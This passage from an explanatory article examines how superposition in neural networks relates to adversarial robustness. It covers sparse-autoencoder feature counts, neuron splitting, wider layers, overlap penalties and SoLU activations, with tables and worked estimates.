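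They also counted active latents on attacked images. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The PGD result fits the idea that attacks work by activating many overlapping features. However, an autoencoder fitted to ordinary images may also activate many spurious latents on attacked ones.

### When the feature count rises

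Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer, added up each latent's activity over many inputs, and divided by the total to get its share $p_i$. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Bigr), \qquad \psi = F/N,$$

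where $N$ is the number of neurons. Four latents with equal shares give $F = 4$, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 2.6. Bereska and colleagues speak of superposition when $\psi$ exceeds 1. In toy networks with 20 features and five neurons, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights.

In image classifiers, the effect of adversarial training on the feature count $F$ depended on the task and the network's capacity. The count rose to as much as double with two classes and fell by up to 60 per cent with ten. Networks with a single hidden layer of eight neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the count fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late layers, but the rise disappeared when the network was a quarter as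 wide.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes a network with spare capacity add features that help it resist attacks, while a network without spare capacity has to prune features. Some of their results don't fit this account well. In three-class tasks, for example, moderate adversarial training raised the number of features and stronger training lowered it again.

These findings needn't contradict those of Gorton and Lewis. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Bereska and colleagues would expect fewer features after adversarial training on such a hard task. The two measures also differ, since the reconstruction error depends on how much a few latents leave out of each image, whereas $F$ depends on how evenly activity is spread across the latents over all images.

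Suppose every feature in a layer of 20 neurons has its own neuron, so that no features overlap before or after adversarial training. Before this training, the layer uses 15 features equally often, ten at a time. Afterwards, it uses 20 equally often, five at a time. With eight active latents, the reconstruction error falls from 20 per cent to zero, which suggests less superposition, but $F$ rises from 15 to 20, which suggests more.

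A decisive experiment would have to change the overlap between features while keeping the network's width, features, sparsity and accuracy on ordinary inputs the same. Bereska and colleagues propose restricting superposition through the architecture and then measuring robustness. They also suggest training one dictionary jointly on an ordinary and a robust network to see whether the robust one replaces vulnerable features or adds new versions of them. To test unfamiliar inputs, the experimenter would also have to count false activations on new kinds of natural images, since resistance to attacks could improve without changing how often false activations occur.

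### Splitting neurons

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, changed the architecture more directly. They trained a small network, then replaced each hidden neuron with two or four sub-neurons that divide its inputs among them. They copied the output weights and deleted the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights the same. They then trained the split and unsplit networks for the same length of time.

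In one task, a network had to decide whether any of eight clauses was true. A clause was true if all four of its conditions held, and no two clauses shared a condition. A network with eight hidden neurons was correct on 78.7 per cent of test cases. Splitting each neuron in two at random raised accuracy to 88.7 per cent, and a split that kept each clause's inputs together raised it to 99.4 per cent.

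Random splits help because they separate most pairs of clauses. In the unsplit network, every neuron receives the inputs of every clause and can mix any two. After a random split, a sub-neuron receives all eight inputs of two given clauses with a probability of about $(1/2)^8$, or 1 in 256. Splitting doubles the number of neurons, so the expected number that receive all eight inputs falls by a factor of about 128.

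Random splitting can send a clause's four inputs to different sub-neurons. Each sub-neuron has about a 1 in 16 chance of receiving all four, so with 16 sub-neurons, roughly four clauses in ten would have no sub-neuron that does. This may explain why random splitting did worse than splitting by clause.

With photographs, Kong and colleagues had to estimate which inputs belong together. The table shows the percentage accuracy of small classifiers given CLIP's image vectors for CIFAR-100.

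| Hidden neurons before the split | Not split | Split by estimated features | Split at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 77.1 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.3 |

Random splits did as well here as splits by estimated features, perhaps because the estimated groups didn't match the real features. The gain from splitting almost disappears in wide layers, where features don't have to share neurons as much. It grows with the number of classes. In a layer of ten neurons, splitting by estimated features added 0.9 points with 40 classes and 5.8 with 100.

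Less interference may explain these gains, but splitting neurons also gives the layer more dimensions. With four hidden neurons, all 100 class scores depend on only four numbers. The extra neurons are probably not the whole explanation, because networks with as many sub-neurons and nonzero weights generally did worse when the inputs were not strictly divided among the sub-neurons.

Kong and colleagues also report that the neurons' weight vectors became less similar. This is weaker evidence, because sub-neurons with fewer inputs in common tend to have less similar weights whatever they learn. The accuracies in the table are for new photographs of familiar classes, so they don't show whether splitting reduces errors on unfamiliar classes.

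### Wider layers and penalties on overlap

Widening a layer without splitting its neurons requires more weights but leaves more room between feature directions. The random estimate shows how much this could help, again with features of strength 1 and a threshold of 0.5.

| Dimensions | Features | Active at once | Expected false activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5,000 | 20 | 29 |
| 1,024 | 5,000 | 20 | 0.9 |
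| 1,024 | 10,000 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 1,024 | 10,000 | 40 | 57 |

Doubling the network's width removes nearly all the false activations, even if the network then stores twice as many features. But if twice as many features are also active at once, there are more false activations than before. Training may leave some of the new dimensions nearly unused, because weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can confine activations to a few directions.

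Against attacks, extra width protected the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues but hardly helped their image classifiers.

Another option is to keep the width and penalise overlap during training by adding a term such as

$$\lambda \sum_{i<j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

to the loss. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on a language model with two billion parameters. The penalty reduced the overlap between the directions in the model's feature dictionary, and the fine-tuned model's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a model without it. This is encouraging, but dictionary directions are only candidates for the features the model uses.

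A penalty on the overlap between all pairs of features also can't reduce overlap much in a crowded layer, where the typical overlap of random directions is already close to the lower limit. It can achieve more if training has made some overlaps much larger than random, but those may be the useful ones, like the overlap that lets "December" contribute to "Christmas".

The activation function can suppress interference too. A softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax probability, which preserves strong responses and nearly removes weak ones. For example, values of 4, 1 and 0 become about 3.7, 0.05 and 0. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) reports that SoLU disrupted the representations of the small network MobileNetV3, but changed the accuracy of ConvNeXt, which relies less on interference, by only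 about 1 per cent. Suppressing interference therefore seems to do the least harm in networks that have little of it.

### What a network loses by sharing less

With less sharing, a layer of fixed width has room for fewer features. Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples, making a network robust always means giving up some of the capacity that superposition provides. The table compares three arrangements of the two-neuron layer from the pentagon example to show what this could mean for unfamiliar inputs. The threshold is 0.35, as before, and a dropped feature is assumed to add nothing to the activation vector.

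| Arrangement | Features kept | Detected in the cat at a window | Detected in a page of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | all five | wheel | text |
| Two opposite pairs | wheel and water, fur and window | nothing | nothing |
| Right angles | wheel, fur | fur | nothing |

Arranging the features in opposite pairs or at right angles removes the false wheel. In opposite pairs, fur and window cancel, so the network misses both. This matters because adversarial training in the toy networks tends to keep features in opposite directions. At right angles, the network reads fur correctly but cannot represent the window.

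Neither alternative can detect text, which also makes some new inputs harder to recognize as new. A page of text alone produces no activation, so a detector that checks whether familiar features are absent could flag it. But a cat lying on a newspaper produces the same vector as a cat alone, so no detector that uses only this layer can flag the newspaper. Dietterich and Guyer found new classes easier to detect when a network had learned from more classes, so dropping features might well make them harder to detect.

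Extra width could ease this trade-off. In the wide networks that Bereska and colleagues studied, adversarial training raised the feature count. If the added latents are real features, such a network could become more robust without losing the features that reveal something new. Researchers could test this by training networks of several widths, with and without adversarial training or an overlap penalty, and then showing them new kinds of natural images. They would need to count false activations and missed features separately, because the alternatives to the pentagon reduce false activations but increase missed features. No one appears to have published such an experiment.
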